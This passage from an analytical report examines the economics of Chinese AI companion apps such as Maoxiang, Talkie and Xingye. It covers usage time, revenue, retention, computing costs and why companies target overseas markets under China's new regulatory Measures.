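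Evidence about adults comes mainly from the companion apps themselves. Huxiu's article on Maoxiang reports research in which users were most attracted by being remembered, accompanied and understood. More than half of the app's users are women, and 43.4 percent are over 35, although the article's headline associates the app with young people. Some of the users counted as over 35 may be children using a parent's phone, but the figures don't show how many.

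Economic Observer also quotes a technology executive who had studied several AI companion companies. The executive said some products were aimed very precisely at girls in the second year of junior high school in small cities, who would use an app for two or three hours at a time and were willing to pay. This is one person's account of unnamed products, but if it is accurate, the Measures now ban a core part of those companies' business, because pupils in that year are usually 13 or 14 and may not have virtual partners.

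People also spend more time on companion apps than on other AI apps. Maoxiang's users average 14.8 minutes a day, according to *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), another article on Huxiu. TechNode puts the figure for users of AI-native apps as a whole at 183 minutes a month, or about 6 minutes a day. The real gap may be smaller if Maoxiang's figure averages only the days when a person opened the app. Still, user counts understate how much time people spend on these services.

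### Revenue, retention and computing costs

Maoxiang earns a lot for its size. The analytics firm Sensor Tower ranked it first by revenue among generative AI apps in China's iPhone app store in the first quarter of 2026. Huxiu reports that purchases on Apple devices have passed 22 million US dollars since the app's launch, excluding Android purchases and advertising revenue.

Wang gives a much lower figure of about $2.27 million for the year from May 2025 to May 2026. Both figures could be right only if Maoxiang earned nearly all its money outside that year, but Huxiu describes revenue as rising after the number of users fell in 2025. The larger figure seems more reliable because it has a named source and fits the app's first place in the ranking.

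Most purchases are one-yuan top-ups, not subscriptions. One yuan buys 100 units of "cat food", the app's currency, and a chapter of a story based on the user's chats costs less than that. However, one user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. Huxiu attributes the rise in revenue partly to more advertising and charging, and partly to the remaining users, who had put so much time and money into their characters that they found it hard to leave.

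A shrinking app may look less important in a ranking even as its remaining users become more attached and spend more. The rules on dependence are meant to protect these users.

MiniMax's accounts for Talkie and Xingye show how little most users bring in:

| January to September 2025 | Talkie and Xingye together |
|---|---|
| Revenue | US$18.75 million |
| Part from advertising | US$11.19 million |
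| Average monthly users | 20.05 million |
| People who paid at least once | 1.39 million |
| Average spending per paying user | US$5 |

Revenue per monthly user was about 10 US cents a month, most of it from advertisers. This figure may not apply to Xingye, because most of the users were probably on Talkie. For comparison, customers of Hailuo AI, MiniMax's video generator, spent an average of 56 dollars in the same nine months.

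Keeping users is difficult too. The two apps gained 51 million new users in that period, more than twice their average monthly audience. Most people who try a companion evidently do not stay, which agrees with the failed founder's estimate that no more than about 30 percent returned the next day. Companies therefore have to keep paying to attract people who leave. The low case of 3 to 6 million covered users may also include many who opened an app for one evening and never formed a continuous emotional interaction.

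Every conversation also uses computing power, whether or not the user pays. MiniMax reports in the financial section of its prospectus that running its models accounted for 92.7 percent of its cost of sales. The gross margin on its consumer products, including Talkie, Xingye and Hailuo AI, was only 4.7 percent, before research, marketing and office costs were deducted. This was up from 2024, when the products cost more to run than they earned.

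Companion companies can lose money even with a large audience. Character.AI, an American company, still had about 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy, according to the Huxiu article that compares it with Maoxiang. It was losing 8 to 9 million dollars a month. Its subscription revenue had peaked at 2.8 million dollars, and its monthly computing bill had once reached 10 million dollars.

Economic Observer reports that some companion companies responded to such costs in 2026 by limiting conversation memory and the better models to paying users. This weakens the continuity that Article 2 requires for free users, but a provider could hardly escape the Measures this way, since it would still sell a lasting relationship to paying users. The change may also hurt free users who had grown attached, because their companion suddenly loses its memory of past conversations.

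### Why companies look abroad

Chinese companies have a strong commercial reason to offer AI companions abroad. A person at ByteDance's cloud business told Economic Observer that Europe and North America account for about 60 percent of spending on AI companionship, while Latin America, South-East Asia and India account for about 30 percent. Customers in South-East Asia and India spend less, but advertising to them is cheap, which suits start-ups.

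Economic Observer describes a cluster of small companies in Guangzhou, many founded by former employees of live-streaming platforms. One team releases several versions of nearly the same app to see which succeeds. The newspaper's source says an app with 100,000 daily users normally makes a profit of several million yuan a year. The failed founder's app had 100,000 monthly users, a far smaller audience, so the two accounts are compatible.

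People spend much longer on some overseas apps. The newspaper reports 75 to 80 minutes a day for Character.AI and 150 minutes for the core users of FlowGPT, whose main companion app, Emochi, is aimed at foreign markets. A FlowGPT developer said that products in this business usually contain sexual or violent material that would be impossible to offer in China. Maoxiang is a more restricted product, so its 14.8 minutes does not show that Chinese users have less need for company.

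In Enjoy-AI Town, a recent success, players create a character and live a simulated life. Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026) reports revenue of 3.01 million dollars in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, nearly five times as much as in the previous 30 days. The United States accounted for 85.9 percent of it. In that month, the app earned about a seventh of what Maoxiang had earned on Apple devices since Maoxiang launched. Revenue grew even though users complained that the app's characters mixed up memories and repeated themselves.

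MiniMax's overall accounts are a poor guide to this trend. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that 60.8 percent of revenue came from outside mainland China, down from 71.8 percent a year earlier. Most of the company's growth came from selling access to its models to businesses and developers, and the announcement gives no separate figure for Talkie or Xingye, so the drop may not mean that either app is returning to the home market.

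Company-wide totals are also less useful for measuring the market that the Measures govern because they include overseas users. If half a million people talk to a Guangzhou developer's characters every day but all of them live abroad, none of them count as covered users.
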